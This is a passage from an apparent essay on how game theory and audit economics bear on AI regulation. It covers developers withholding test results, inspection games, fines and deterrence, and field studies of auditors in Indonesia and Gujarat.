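Silence is much less damning when it could have an innocent explanation. Dye analysed this case in 1985 for companies that may or may not have news about their own value, and Jung and Kwon extended his analysis in 1988.

In the earlier example, 80% of systems are safe. If each developer also has a 70% chance of holding a conclusive test result, then out of 100 developers, 56 have proof of safety and show it, 14 have proof of danger and withhold it, and 30 have no result. Of those 30, 24 have safe systems. The regulator therefore sees 44 silent developers, and the chance that any one of them has a safe system is 24/44, or about 55%. If the regulator knew that a silent developer had a conclusive result, the silence would prove that its system was dangerous.

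The withheld results do no harm in this example, because the regulator needs to be 91% sure that a system is safe before approving it. It would refuse an untested system even if it knew the developer was hiding nothing. Withholding matters when the regulator is initially more optimistic. The following table uses the same payoffs, 1 for approving a safe system and −10 for approving an unsafe one, and assumes that every developer with a good result shows it.

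| Share of systems that are safe | Chance that a silent developer's system is safe | Decision on silent developers | Regulator's payoff per 100 systems | Payoff if it could see who had a result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | refuse | 56 | 56 |
| 95% | 85% | refuse | 66.5 | 80 |
| 98% | 94% | approve | 78 | 92 |

If 95% of systems are safe, the regulator refuses every developer that discloses no results, because it cannot tell those that have none from those hiding bad ones. It would approve the developers that have none if it could identify them. If 98% are safe, it approves all the developers that disclose nothing, and 1.4 of every 100 systems reach the market even though their developers know they are dangerous.

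Making evidence more common helps, but slowly. If a developer has evidence with probability q, those with evidence hide any score below 100 × √(1 − q) ÷ (1 + √(1 − q)) on the scale from 0 to 100. The regulator assigns this same score to a developer that discloses nothing. The cut-off is 35 when 70% of developers have evidence, 24 when 90% do, and still 9 when 99% do.

### Choosing whether to test

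These examples fix the share of developers with results, but developers can choose whether to test. Suppose again that 95% of systems are safe, that developers don't know whether their own system is, and that a test gives a conclusive result 70% of the time. If the regulator can see who has tested, it will approve an untested system, since a 95% chance of safety is enough for approval. A developer can only lose by testing, so nobody tests. The regulator's payoff is then 45 per 100 systems, well below the 80 it seemed to gain from seeing who had results.

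Suppose instead that the regulator cannot see whether a developer has tested. If it expects everyone to test, it refuses developers who report nothing, so all of them test as long as testing is cheap, and the payoff is 66.5. But if it expects nobody to test, it approves developers who report nothing, so nobody tests and the payoff is 45 again. A regulator that could commit in advance could guarantee 66.5 by announcing that it will approve nothing without a good result. Keeping to this is hard when a developer applies with an untested system that is 95% likely to be safe.

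*Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2022) reaches a stronger conclusion about hidden testing. In its model, a sender decides how much to learn, then whether to pay a third party to certify what it found. More precise evidence costs more. The receiver acts on its best estimate, which the sender wants to be as high as possible. If the receiver can watch the testing, the receiver learns nothing in any equilibrium. Possible bad results offset the good ones, so a test cannot raise a rational receiver's estimate on average, and the sender has no reason to pay for a visible one.

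If a receiver who cannot see testing assumed that nobody tested, a sender could gain by testing, certifying good news and withholding bad news. So senders do test if evidence and certification are cheap enough, and the receiver learns something. Whitmeyer and Zhang conclude that the receiver never does better by observing the testing and often does worse.

They also find that a small certification fee helps the receiver. If certification were free, a sender could skip the test, have the third party certify that it had learned nothing, and earn the average estimate. A fee discourages this because a sender that tests pays it only when the news is good. This result seems hard to apply to AI, since no outside firm could easily certify that a company had learned nothing about its own model.

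The advice not to watch depends on the sender's gain rising steadily with the receiver's estimate, which is truer of a share price than of a licence. If a developer needs a licence and the regulator presumes its system is unsafe, it gets nothing without testing, but in the 80% example testing wins approval 56% of the time. The developer would therefore test even with the regulator watching, provided the test cost less than 56% of the value of approval.

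A developer can also run several tests and show only the best result. Suppose 80% of systems are safe, and a safe system passes a certain test 90% of the time while an unsafe one passes 20% of the time. A pass on a single test then raises the chance that the system is safe to about 95%, and the regulator approves. If developers secretly run the test up to three times and show only a pass, an unsafe system gets one 49% of the time (assuming the runs are independent). The chance of safety given a pass is then only 89%, and the regulator should refuse. Each document the developer shows is genuine, but the regulator needs to know how many tests were run to interpret it. Ideally, the developer would have to register each test before starting it.

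Senders prefer coarse evidence too. In Whitmeyer and Zhang's model, the sender gathers evidence that can produce at most two findings, one good enough to certify and one that it hides. Similarly, a developer that reports only that its AI model is "below the threshold" for some dangerous capability tells the regulator that the model passed, but not how close it came to the threshold.

### When some of the evidence is fake

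Long relaxes the assumption that evidence is always true. In the model, a profit-seeking vehicle agency sells certificates to owners of used cars. Some certificates show the car's true quality, and the rest show a random number. Buyers know what share are fake but can't tell which ones.

If every certificate is accurate, the agency earns most by charging 25 points on the 0 to 100 scale. Only sellers with the better half of the cars buy a certificate, so the agency earns 12.5 per seller. If a quarter of the certificates are random, the agency can charge about 22, and everyone except the owners of the worst cars buys one, so it earns about 22 per seller. Owners of bad cars buy because a random certificate might overrate their car. Car buyers treat a certificate of 90 as worth 80, and a certificate of 10 as worth 20. As the share of random certificates approaches 100%, the agency's profit approaches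 50 per seller, four times what it earns when every certificate is accurate.

At that point the certificates contain almost no information, and sellers pay for them mainly because buyers would be suspicious of a car without one. Similarly, if every AI developer submitted an outside evaluation, a regulator could not conclude from this that the evaluations were any good. This is a particular worry if developers choose and pay their evaluators, because the evaluators then have a motive to be lax that is similar to the agency's.

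A regulator can tolerate some faked results. If all developers have conclusive results and 80% of systems are safe, it can approve every developer with a good result as long as no more than 40% of those with unsafe systems can fake one. This is the same limit as in the basic signalling game.

### Taxes, liability and mandatory tests

A regulator might hope to avoid these problems by charging developers for the harm their systems cause and leaving them to decide what to test and release. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, examine when this works. In their model, a developer can first release a system to a limited number of users, which may reveal how harmful it is, and then release it to everyone or withdraw it. The developer expects less harm than the rest of society does, and only the developer knows how much less.

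Full liability aligns the developer's decision with the regulator's only if they agree about the risk. Suppose a release would earn the developer 10 and might cause harm worth 100. The regulator thinks the chance of harm is 20%, and the developer thinks it is 5%. The developer expects to pay 5 in damages, so it goes ahead, although the regulator expects harm of 20.

An upfront tax equal to the regulator's own estimate of 20 would stop this release, whatever the developer believed. But the tax that gets every decision right in the model has to correct for the developer's optimism, so the regulator needs to know what the developer believes. Since more optimistic developers would pay more, a developer that was asked would pretend to be more worried than it was. (This turns the usual suspicion around, because here a company gains by exaggerating the dangers of its own product.)

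If the regulator cannot learn these beliefs, it can still get the final release decision right with a crude tax, by charging nothing for a system it considers beneficial and taking all the revenue from one it considers harmful. A tax works less well at the test stage. Suppose the chance of learning about the harm rises with the square root of the number of test users, and the regulator wants 900 users. A developer that sees the benefit of testing, relative to its cost, as twice what the regulator does wants 3,600 users, and one that sees it as three times as high wants 8,100. A single tax per user would shrink both tests but generally leave them at different sizes, so it can't bring both to 900. A limit of 900 can, because both developers want more users than that. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the best policy is a mandatory test of a set size, followed by a decision to approve or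 withdraw.

They note that a tax could match this policy if it jumped sharply enough to make any other test size unprofitable, but such a tax would effectively be a limit.

Bankruptcy weakens liability further. Suppose a developer agrees with the regulator that the chance of harm is 20%, but it cannot pay more than the 10 it earned. It expects to pay only 2, so it releases the system. Guerreiro and colleagues find that mandatory testing with approval still works when the developer's liability is capped in this way.

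The model favours the regulator by treating society's beliefs as the standard for a good decision and the developer's optimism as a fixed difference of opinion. If the developer is optimistic because it knows something the regulator doesn't, liability lets it act on that knowledge, while an approval rule may block a useful release. The model also assumes that everyone sees the test results. If the developer had to run the test but could withhold the results, the disclosure game would apply again, except that the regulator would know the test had been run. If the test always gave a result, the regulator could infer from silence that the result was bad. But Guerreiro and colleagues allow for tests that reveal nothing, so a developer could claim that its test had revealed nothing.

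### Are people sceptical enough of silence?

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the unravelling argument with a simple laboratory game in which a sender with private information chose whether to disclose it to a receiver. They also asked both sides what they believed. Senders disclosed favourable information but withheld more unfavourable information than the theory predicts. How much senders withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to react, and these expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence, at least without repeated feedback.

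This example shows how credulous receivers stop the unravelling. Suppose the sender has a number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and wants the receiver to guess high. If all receivers were fully sceptical, a sender with a 2 would reveal it, because silence would lead to a guess of 1. Now suppose 60% of receivers infer nothing from silence and guess 3, the average of the five numbers. Senders with a 1 or a 2 stay silent, and the sceptical receivers guess 1.5. The average guess is then 2.4, so a sender with a 2 does better by staying silent. Receivers overestimate the silent senders' numbers by 0.9 on average.

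In the example with 95% of systems safe, a regulator that treated silence as uninformative would approve every silent developer and get a payoff of 45 instead of 66.5. Regulators have more time and staff than participants in laboratory experiments, and they may be more suspicious by profession. But they get little feedback to learn from. A regulator decides on only a few frontier AI systems a year, and if nothing goes wrong after a release, it may never find out whether the developer withheld a bad result.

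### What AI developers publish and leave out

If unravelling worked well for AI, developers whose evaluations were reassuring would publish enough detail to prove it. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in their position paper, *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, that developers publish least about the claims that matter most. They also list the details that developers usually leave out.

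| Kind of claim | What developers usually leave out |
|---|---|
| The model refuses harmful requests | The requests used, the instructions to raters, the reason for the pass mark |
| Training made the model less toxic | The model that scored the outputs during training, and the evaluation code |
| Outside testers found no dangerous help with weapons | The test protocol and the reason for setting the danger threshold where it is |
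| The model resists attempts to get round its safeguards | The attempts used and the scoring rules |
| The overall risk is low | A clear method, and access for independent testers |

These are the paper's general judgements, and it gives no counts to support phrases such as "almost never released". It also cites the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they disclose. The average score was 40 out of 100. Six major developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, scored zero on disclosing information about their models. None adequately reported how far their training data overlapped with their tests, which matters because a model may do well on questions it has already seen.

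Even relatively open developers withhold some safety information. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published a technical report and a risk assessment, and Britain's AI Security Institute evaluated the model independently. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe this as the most cooperative disclosure currently observable. But key parts of the risk assessment were redacted, and outsiders could not reproduce the results behind the safety claims.

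A developer with good results can have an honest reason to withhold them, so a gap in the evidence isn't always a hidden failure. For example, a detailed test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon may itself help someone make one. But withholding for this reason also helps developers with bad results. In the example with 80% of systems safe, suppose 30% of the developers with good results withhold them because publication would be dangerous. The chance that a silent developer's system is safe then rises from 55% to 67%, which makes every silent developer look safer, including the 14 hiding bad results.

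Showing the evidence in confidence to a regulator or another trusted reviewer would remove most of this excuse. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose something similar for conference papers. Authors would publish their evidence if that was safe, and otherwise show it to a confidential panel. If they could do neither, they could still describe their result but not rely on it to claim that a model was below a danger threshold or fit for release. A regulator could adopt the same rule. Evidence that nobody outside the company had seen would not count towards approval, so the regulator would not have to decide whether the developer's reason for secrecy was honest.

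Silence is also easier to interpret if the developer has said in advance what it will test. Many developers publish safety frameworks, which describe how they will identify and manage severe risks, and some laws now refer to these frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so developers could raise their scores substantially without inventing new methods.

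These scores measure what companies promise in writing, and a company may test more than it promises. Vague promises still make omissions hard to spot. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, and that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. If a framework doesn't say which results count as failures, a regulator can't tell whether the developer has left out a failing result. Most companies also scored near zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody has identified yet. A regulator doesn't know what evidence to ask for about those risks, so it can't notice that any is missing.

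## Inspection and penalties

A developer may be able to hide a bad result just by keeping quiet, but if it makes a false claim to the regulator, it risks punishment if the regulator can check that claim. Whether this risk keeps developers honest depends on how much they would gain by lying and how often inspectors visit and discover the truth.

### How much inspection honesty requires

Suppose a developer must complete safety tests before releasing a system. It can run the tests, which delays the release, or skip them and claim to have run them. Releasing early is worth G to the developer. The regulator inspects a share r of all claims that the tests were run, and an inspection exposes a false claim with probability d, the detection rate. A developer caught making a false claim loses the early release and pays a fine F.

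A false claim therefore succeeds with probability 1 − r·d and fails with probability r·d. Lying does not pay if

(1 − r·d) × G ≤ r·d × F, or equivalently r·d ≥ G ÷ (F + G).

The EU's AI Act caps fines on developers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover. A hypothetical developer with a turnover of €20 billion would face a fine of at most €0.6 billion. If releasing early is worth €1 billion to that developer, r·d must be at least 1/1.6, or 62.5%, to deter a false claim. If inspectors expose only half of the false claims they inspect, r·d cannot exceed 50%, so even inspecting every claim would not be enough.

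The following table shows the share of claims the regulator must inspect, with the fine fixed at €0.6 billion.

| Detection rate | Early release worth €0.2bn | Early release worth €0.5bn | Early release worth €1bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 45% | 62.5% |
| 80% | 31% | 57% | 78% |
| 50% | 50% | 91% | not possible |
| 25% | 100% | not possible | not possible |
| 10% | not possible | not possible | not possible |

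These figures assume that the regulator can take back the early release. If the developer has already earned its €1 billion by the time of the inspection, the condition becomes r·d ≥ G ÷ F. In this example G ÷ F is 167%, so a developer would lie even if it were certain to be caught. Inspecting before release therefore matters a great deal when the law caps the fine.

Mistaken accusations also weaken deterrence, because punishing honest developers reduces the advantage of being honest. If the regulator inspects everyone and wrongly fines 10% of honest developers, the detection rate needed for deterrence rises from 62.5% to about 66%.

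Unverifiable claims weaken the threat of inspection more than they weaken the other threats. Stephenson's court can learn from a record's cost alone, but inspectors have to check the claim itself. If they cannot tell whether it is true, d is zero, and larger fines and more frequent inspections make no difference. AI developers make many claims that are hard to verify. An inspector can check from computer logs whether a developer ran a test, but will find it much harder to check whether its staff tried seriously to bring out the model's dangerous abilities.

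A developer may also be able to choose which false claim to make. Suppose it can gain the same €1 billion by skipping the tests, which inspectors would notice 90% of the time, or by running them half-heartedly, which they would notice 10% of the time. If the regulator inspects 70% of claims, the chance of catching the false claim, r·d, is 63% for skipped tests and 7% for half-hearted ones. The developer will then run the tests badly, and stricter checks on whether the tests took place won't help.

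### Why inspectors stop inspecting

The deterrence condition treats the inspection rate as fixed, but inspections cost money, and a regulator that expects honesty has little reason to pay for them. If it stops inspecting, developers have no reason to stay honest. Game theorists call this an inspection game.

Suppose an inspection costs the regulator €2 million and detects a false claim 80% of the time, and an undetected false claim causes expected harm of €100 million. If a share x of claims are false, an inspection prevents expected harm of x × 0.8 × €100 million. This equals the cost of the inspection when x is 2.5%, so the regulator prefers to inspect every claim if x is higher and none if it is lower. Developers lie if the regulator inspects less than 78% of claims and tell the truth if it inspects more. In the only equilibrium, therefore, the regulator inspects 78% of claims and 2.5%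 of claims are false.

The share of false claims depends only on the regulator's costs and benefits, not on the fine. A larger fine lets the regulator inspect less often, and it does so until lying is as attractive as before. In the table below, the regulator's loss includes the cost of inspections and the harm from the false claims it misses.

| Fine | Share of claims inspected | Share of claims that are false | Regulator's loss per claim | Loss if it can commit to inspecting |
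|---|---|---|---|---|
| €0.6bn | 78% | 2.5% | €2.5m | €1.6m |
| €1.2bn | 57% | 2.5% | €2.5m | €1.1m |
| €3bn | 31% | 2.5% | €2.5m | €0.6m |

The last column describes a regulator that can commit to an inspection rate just above the one in the second column. Every developer is then honest, and the regulator pays only for the inspections. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) call this kind of commitment "leadership" in *Inspection games*, a survey of the field. A larger fine does help this regulator, because fewer inspections are then enough to deter lying.

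Because all these inspections find nothing, a finance ministry might reasonably ask after a few years why it is paying for them, and the regulator could save money by quietly stopping. The regulator needs something that prevents this, such as a law that requires it to inspect a fixed share of claims, chosen at random.

Real regulators probably don't adjust as precisely as this game assumes. If an agency's budget covers a fixed number of inspections, a larger fine does reduce lying. But the game shows why a high maximum fine is not enough when the regulator can choose how much to inspect.

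### Agreeing in advance when to check

Economists have studied what a reviewer should do if it can commit to a rule for checking. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considered people who know their own wealth, which others can learn only by paying to verify it. The parties agree in advance when to verify and keep to the agreement. Townsend used this model to explain why so many contracts are simple debt.

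For example, suppose a borrower owes 40 and has a project that will pay between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely. If the borrower repays the 40, the lender has no reason to inspect the accounts. If the borrower says it cannot repay, the lender inspects them and takes whatever the project paid. A borrower whose project paid 70 gains nothing by claiming it paid 30, because the lender would inspect the accounts and take all 70. So borrowers don't lie, and the lender has to inspect only when the project pays less than 40, which happens 40% of the time.

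As in the inspection game, the checks never catch anyone, because only borrowers who really cannot pay claim that they can't. A lender that knew this would prefer not to pay for checks. The arrangement works because the lender committed to checking beforehand.

The lender checks the claims that would benefit the person making them. An AI regulator could similarly attach standard restrictions to every release. It could then inspect only the developers that ask for lighter restrictions by claiming their system is safe, since developers that accept the standard ones have made no claim worth checking.

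If the reviewer can also impose penalties, it doesn't need to check every suspicious claim, and later economists worked out rules for checking at random. *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* (Jaag, 2026) models a regulator that relies on firms' reports, backed by legally required random audits and a capped penalty. The regulator also sets a charge to discourage the risky activity. The more of that activity it permits, the more it has to spend on audits to keep the reports truthful, so the charge should be higher when audits are expensive.

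The deterrence condition implies that a regulator with few inspectors could limit the size of early releases, which would make lying less profitable. With a fine of €0.6 billion and a detection rate of 80%, the regulator must inspect 78% of claims to deter lying when an early release is worth €1 billion, but only 31% when it is worth €0.2 billion. Jaag's model has a similar implication, although it is not about AI.

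### How the US Supreme Court chooses what to review

The Supreme Court receives far more appeals than it can hear, and it has few ways to punish lower-court judges who ignore its rulings. It cannot dismiss them or cut their pay. *Strategic Auditing in a Political Hierarchy* (Cameron, Segal and Songer, 2000) models how the Court might still get lower courts to comply by reviewing a small number of their decisions.

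In the model, a court must decide whether to admit evidence from a police search or exclude it because the search was too intrusive. Anyone can see some of the facts, such as whether the police searched a home or a car and whether they had a warrant. Others emerge only from close study of the testimony, such as whether the police had good grounds for suspicion. The lower court knows all the facts, but the Supreme Court sees only the public facts and the lower court's decision unless it makes the effort to conduct a full review.

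Suppose the Supreme Court is conservative and the lower court is liberal, so the lower court would exclude evidence from some searches that the Supreme Court considers acceptable. If the lower court admits the evidence, the Supreme Court has no reason to review the case, because it would admit anything a more liberal court admits. If the lower court excludes the evidence, the search may be one that the Supreme Court considers acceptable.

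In such a case, the lower court loses 1 if the evidence ends up admitted, and a further ε for the embarrassment if the Supreme Court reverses its decision. It therefore loses 1 if it admits the evidence, whereas if it excludes the evidence it loses 1 + ε when the Supreme Court reviews the case and nothing otherwise. The lower court follows the Supreme Court's wishes only if the chance of review is at least 1 ÷ (1 + ε). This is the deterrence condition again, with a gain of 1, a fine of ε and a detection rate of 100%, because a full review reveals everything. If ε is one half, the Supreme Court must review two-thirds of these decisions, and if judges didn't mind being reversed at all, it would have to review every one.

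The public facts determine whether review is worthwhile. If a search looks very intrusive from the public facts alone, the lower court was probably right to exclude the evidence even by the Supreme Court's standard, so the Supreme Court lets the decision stand. A liberal lower court can therefore exclude evidence in some cases where the hidden facts would have justified the search. In less clear cases, both courts randomise, as in the inspection game. In the worked example, conducting a review is half as bad for the Supreme Court as letting a wrong decision stand. The lower court then defies the Supreme Court just often enough that half of its exclusions in these cases are wrong by the Supreme Court's standard. The Supreme Court leaves a third of these wrong exclusions unreviewed, so they stand.

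Cameron and colleagues tested the model on 273 search cases that litigants appealed to the Supreme Court between 1972 and 1986, when the Court was stable and conservative on criminal justice. They used the public facts of each search to score how intrusive it looked, and estimated how liberal the lower court was from the background of the judge who wrote the opinion. Since the Court takes so few cases, they included every case it reviewed and adjusted the statistics for this. They estimated the chance of review as follows.

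| Lower court's decision | Leaning of the lower court's judge | How intrusive the search looked | Chance of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted the evidence | either | most cases | close to 0 |
| Admitted the evidence | either | extremely intrusive | about 15% |
| Excluded the evidence | more liberal | any | about 50% |
| Excluded the evidence | more conservative | less intrusive | about 50% |
| Excluded the evidence | more conservative | more intrusive | about 18% |

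The difference between admitted and excluded evidence is large and statistically significant, but it offers little support for this model in particular, because a conservative court that picked out liberal decisions to overturn would produce the same difference. The drop from 50% to 18% is more distinctive because it shows the Court using the judge's leaning and the public facts together, but it falls just short of statistical significance. Cameron and colleagues also acknowledge that their measures of ideology and case facts are crude, and that the Court takes many cases to settle new questions of law rather than to police lower courts.

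For AI, the model suggests that a regulator with few inspectors should consider who is making a claim and what they would like to be true. A developer that reports its own system as dangerous needs little checking, like a liberal court that admits evidence, because each is acting against its own preference. Inspectors should concentrate on favourable claims, especially when public facts such as the system's size or advertised abilities make them surprising.

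The amount of work a review takes also matters. Cameron and colleagues suggest that the Court will largely abandon a subject that is technically demanding and holds little interest for it. Their example is maritime law, which was once a substantial part of the Court's work but which it has rarely touched in fifty years. Outsiders can reduce the work of review, which may be one reason the Court is more likely to take a case when interest groups or the government's own lawyers file briefs about it. Independent researchers who test AI systems could do the same for a regulator that would otherwise find inspection too burdensome.

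### Certain audits of Indonesian roads

The Supreme Court study shows how a reviewer chooses its cases, but not how much the threat of review changes behaviour. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) measured this directly in a field experiment in 608 Indonesian villages, each about to build a road with a government grant of roughly $9,000. The central government normally audited about 4% of such projects. Olken randomly chose some villages and told them, after they had received the grant but before building began, that auditors would certainly come.

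Olken measured theft by comparing what each village said it had spent on its road with an estimate of what the road had cost to build. For the estimate, engineers dug holes in the finished roads to work out how much sand, rock and gravel the builders had used, and surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. He also had four short test roads built to measure how much material is lost when none is stolen.

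In villages with the usual chance of an audit, 27.7% of the reported spending on roads was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected an audit with certainty. Olken puts the reduction at about eight percentage points across his estimates, although one was under five points and not statistically significant. He also judged the audits cost-effective.

Most of the reduction in theft seems to have come from the threat of an audit. Auditors visited one village in each audited area during construction, mainly to show that the government was serious. Olken found no significant difference in theft between those villages and the ones audited only after he had measured it. This is encouraging for a regulator that relies on a commitment to review, since the villages responded to the announcement before most of them had seen an auditor.

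Even so, nearly a fifth of the money disappeared when an audit was certain. In terms of the deterrence condition, r had risen to almost 100%, but an audit was still unlikely to lead to punishment. The auditors reported problems in 90% of the villages, mostly procedural ones such as badly kept ledgers or missing receipts. These findings were informative, because villages with worse administrative scores also had more money missing. But a missing receipt doesn't prove theft, and village officials were rarely prosecuted. The d in the formula is the chance of finding evidence strong enough to justify the penalty, which can be much lower than the chance of noticing that something looks wrong.

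The size of the penalty mattered too. The auditors read out their findings at a public village meeting, so a village head who faced an election soon had more to lose. Olken's estimates imply that only about 6% of spending was missing in audited villages with an election in the next two years.

The audits also led project officials to hire more of their own relatives, which the auditors did not check. Olken suggests this may have been a substitute for stealing, though relatives may also have been more reliable workers. If it was a substitute, the officials shifted to misconduct that the audits did not cover, as the developer in the earlier example did when it ran its tests half-heartedly.

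Olken also tried getting villagers to do the monitoring. He sent hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for their spending, and in some villages added anonymous comment forms. Attendance rose by about 40%, but overall theft hardly changed. The invitations reduced theft of wages, which villagers had a personal reason to watch, but not theft of materials, which made up about three-quarters of the spending. Public scrutiny of AI developers may have the same weakness, because people are more likely to pursue harms that affect them personally than risks that everyone shares.

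### Who pays the auditor

Inspectors may also choose not to report what they find. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential for pollution had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on 473 of these factories.

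Under the usual system, the audits were nearly worthless. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than the cost of taking all the measurements. Auditors reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit for airborne particles, but when independent teams measured the same chimneys soon afterwards, 59% of readings were over it. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would not attract attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

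For half of the factories, the researchers changed the system in several ways at once.

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid each auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of doing the work.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

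False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so better auditors alone do not explain the improvement. The factories also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest factories accounted for most of the reduction. The factories had good reason to respond, because the regulator punished serious violations. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one factory in ten.

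Because the researchers introduced the changes together, they could not say how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Repeat measurements would do little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to win business, and higher pay would do little if factories could bribe auditors whom nobody checked.

A similar reform for AI would stop developers from choosing and paying their own evaluators, and that part would be fairly easy to copy. Repeating the measurements would be harder. In Gujarat, two teams could sample the same chimney with the same standard equipment and expect similar results. Evaluators of AI systems often have no agreed method, so a disagreement between two of them does not show that either was dishonest.

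### Paying auditors to find problems

Bova and colleagues (2024) argue in *Both eyes open* that a government trying to improve AI audits would see its plan backfire if it paid auditors a bounty for every unsafe developer they caught. In their model, auditors either invest in good methods, which catch unsafe developers 60% of the time, or do cheap audits that catch nobody. Good auditing costs an auditor 1 unit more than it earns from clients, while cheap auditing breaks even. Developers can tell which kind of auditor they face, but the government cannot. In the case of most interest, developers behave safely only when they face a good auditor.

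If auditors earn a bounty for catching unsafe behavior, a good auditor catches no one, because developers behave safely when it audits them. It still pays for its methods, so it loses 1. A cheap auditor also catches no one, but it loses nothing. All auditors therefore end up doing cheap audits, and developers behave unsafely. Increasing the bounty doesn't help, since good auditors never collect it.

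Bova and colleagues propose paying every auditor and taking the money back from any auditor that misses unsafe behaviour. A good auditor deters unsafe behaviour and keeps its payment, while a cheap auditor invites unsafe behaviour, misses it and loses the payment. Auditors therefore do better by auditing well if the payment is more than 1, the extra profit from auditing cheaply. If cheap auditors catch unsafe developers with probability p, they sometimes keep the payment, so it has to be more than 1 ÷ (1 − p²), which is about 1.33 for p = 50%.

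The paper also simulated 50 auditors and 50 developers that learn by copying their more successful peers. With the proposed payments, many auditors, though not all, invested in good methods, but not permanently. Once developers had become reliably safe, auditors could relax without losing their payment, and unsafe behaviour then returned. This resembles the inspection game, where the inspector also stops checking when there is nothing to find. A payment large enough to make nearly all auditors careful also slowed developers when the risk was low and faster development would have been better for society.

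The proposal depends on the government finding out what auditors missed, and the model assumes that it always does. If the government discovered only a quarter of these failures, an auditor who did a cheap audit would keep its payment for three-quarters of the failures it missed, and the payment would have to exceed 4 instead of 1 to make good auditing worthwhile. In Gujarat, repeat measurements revealed auditors' mistakes within weeks. For AI, a government may have to wait for an accident, and many unsafe releases will not cause one.

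### When a fine is not enough

A regulator that cannot improve detection might try to make up for it with larger fines. The deterrence condition gives the smallest fine that works:

F ≥ G × (1 − r·d) ÷ (r·d).

If releasing early is worth €1 billion, the fine must be at least €1 billion when r·d is 50%, €9 billion when it is 10%, and €99 billion when it is 1%. Few companies could pay €99 billion. As with liability, raising the fine above what a company owns does not strengthen the threat. A company with €10 billion in assets and a 5% chance of exposure would risk all of those assets for a gain of about €0.53 billion or more.

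The problem is worse if only an accident would reveal that the claim was false. Suppose there is a 2% chance of such an accident, and the developer has earned its €1 billion by then. The fine would have to be €50 billion to deter the developer. But if an accident were large enough to justify that fine, compensating its victims might already have bankrupted the company, leaving nothing for the regulator to take. A developer that expects this has no reason to care about the fine.

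The deterrence condition doesn't include harm to the public, because the developer compares only its own gain with its own penalty. A small difference in the detection rate can therefore have a very large effect on the expected loss. In the inspection game with a fine of €0.6 billion and a gain of €1 billion, suppose an undetected false claim now causes expected harm of €10 billion. If the detection rate is 65%, the regulator can deter lying by inspecting 96% of claims. Very few developers lie, and the regulator's expected loss is about €3 million per claim. If the detection rate is 60%, even inspecting every claim is not enough to deter lying. Every developer lies, inspectors miss 40% of the false claims, and the expected loss is about €4 billion per claim.

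A fine also doesn't stop developers that are honestly mistaken, and it cannot undo irreversible harm. To prevent such harm, the regulator has to block the release, as it could under the mandatory testing and approval that Guerreiro and colleagues favour. But this power also depends on detecting false claims. If inspectors expose half of them and there is no fine, a developer that skips its tests still has an even chance of getting its early release and loses nothing by trying. If the possible harm is severe enough, the regulator would do better to refuse any release that depends on a claim its inspectors cannot check, even though some of those systems would have been safe.

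## How a veto changes what experts tell their own leaders

A developer's executives may not know whether its claims are true, although an inspector checking those claims usually assumes that the developer knows. The people who ran the tests know most, and the executives who decide on a release depend on what those people tell them. Staff who expect their leaders to misuse a finding may describe it vaguely or leave it out, and then neither the leaders nor the regulator will have it. Dragu and Board model the same problem in government and show how a veto can lead such staff to tell their leaders more.

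### An expert, a policy maker and a court

The model has three players. An expert knows the facts and reports on them to a policy maker, who chooses a policy. A court sees the report but doesn't know the facts, and it can only let the policy stand or restore the status quo. The report is cheap talk, so the expert can claim anything. All three want the policy to fit the facts, but they disagree about which policy fits best.

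Without the court, this is Crawford and Sobel's game from earlier, in which an expert who wanted 0.1 more than the decision maker could credibly report only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3". If the expert wants b more than the decision maker, the line between the two reports falls at 0.5 − 2b. A line at 0.5 would be the most informative, and greater disagreement moves it towards 0, where the lower report disappears. Closer interests allow finer reports, so when b is 0.05 the expert can use three, with lines at about 0.13 and 0.47.

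A company can take the place of the government in Dragu and Board's model. Safety staff know t, a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the leaders want the width of the system's release to equal t. The system is already available at some width, and the regulator can veto any change to that width. The numbers are invented, but the structure is theirs.

The leaders, left alone, would choose the midpoint of whichever range the staff reported. If the veto forces them to choose something narrower, let n be the total narrowing, added up over the two reports. Staff whose t falls exactly on the line must be equally happy with either outcome, or they would change their report. That condition puts the line at

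0.5 − 2b − n.

The veto helps when disagreement has pushed the line too high, because narrowing brings it back towards the middle, but narrowing makes matters worse when disagreement has pushed the line too low.

### Cautious staff with a cautious regulator

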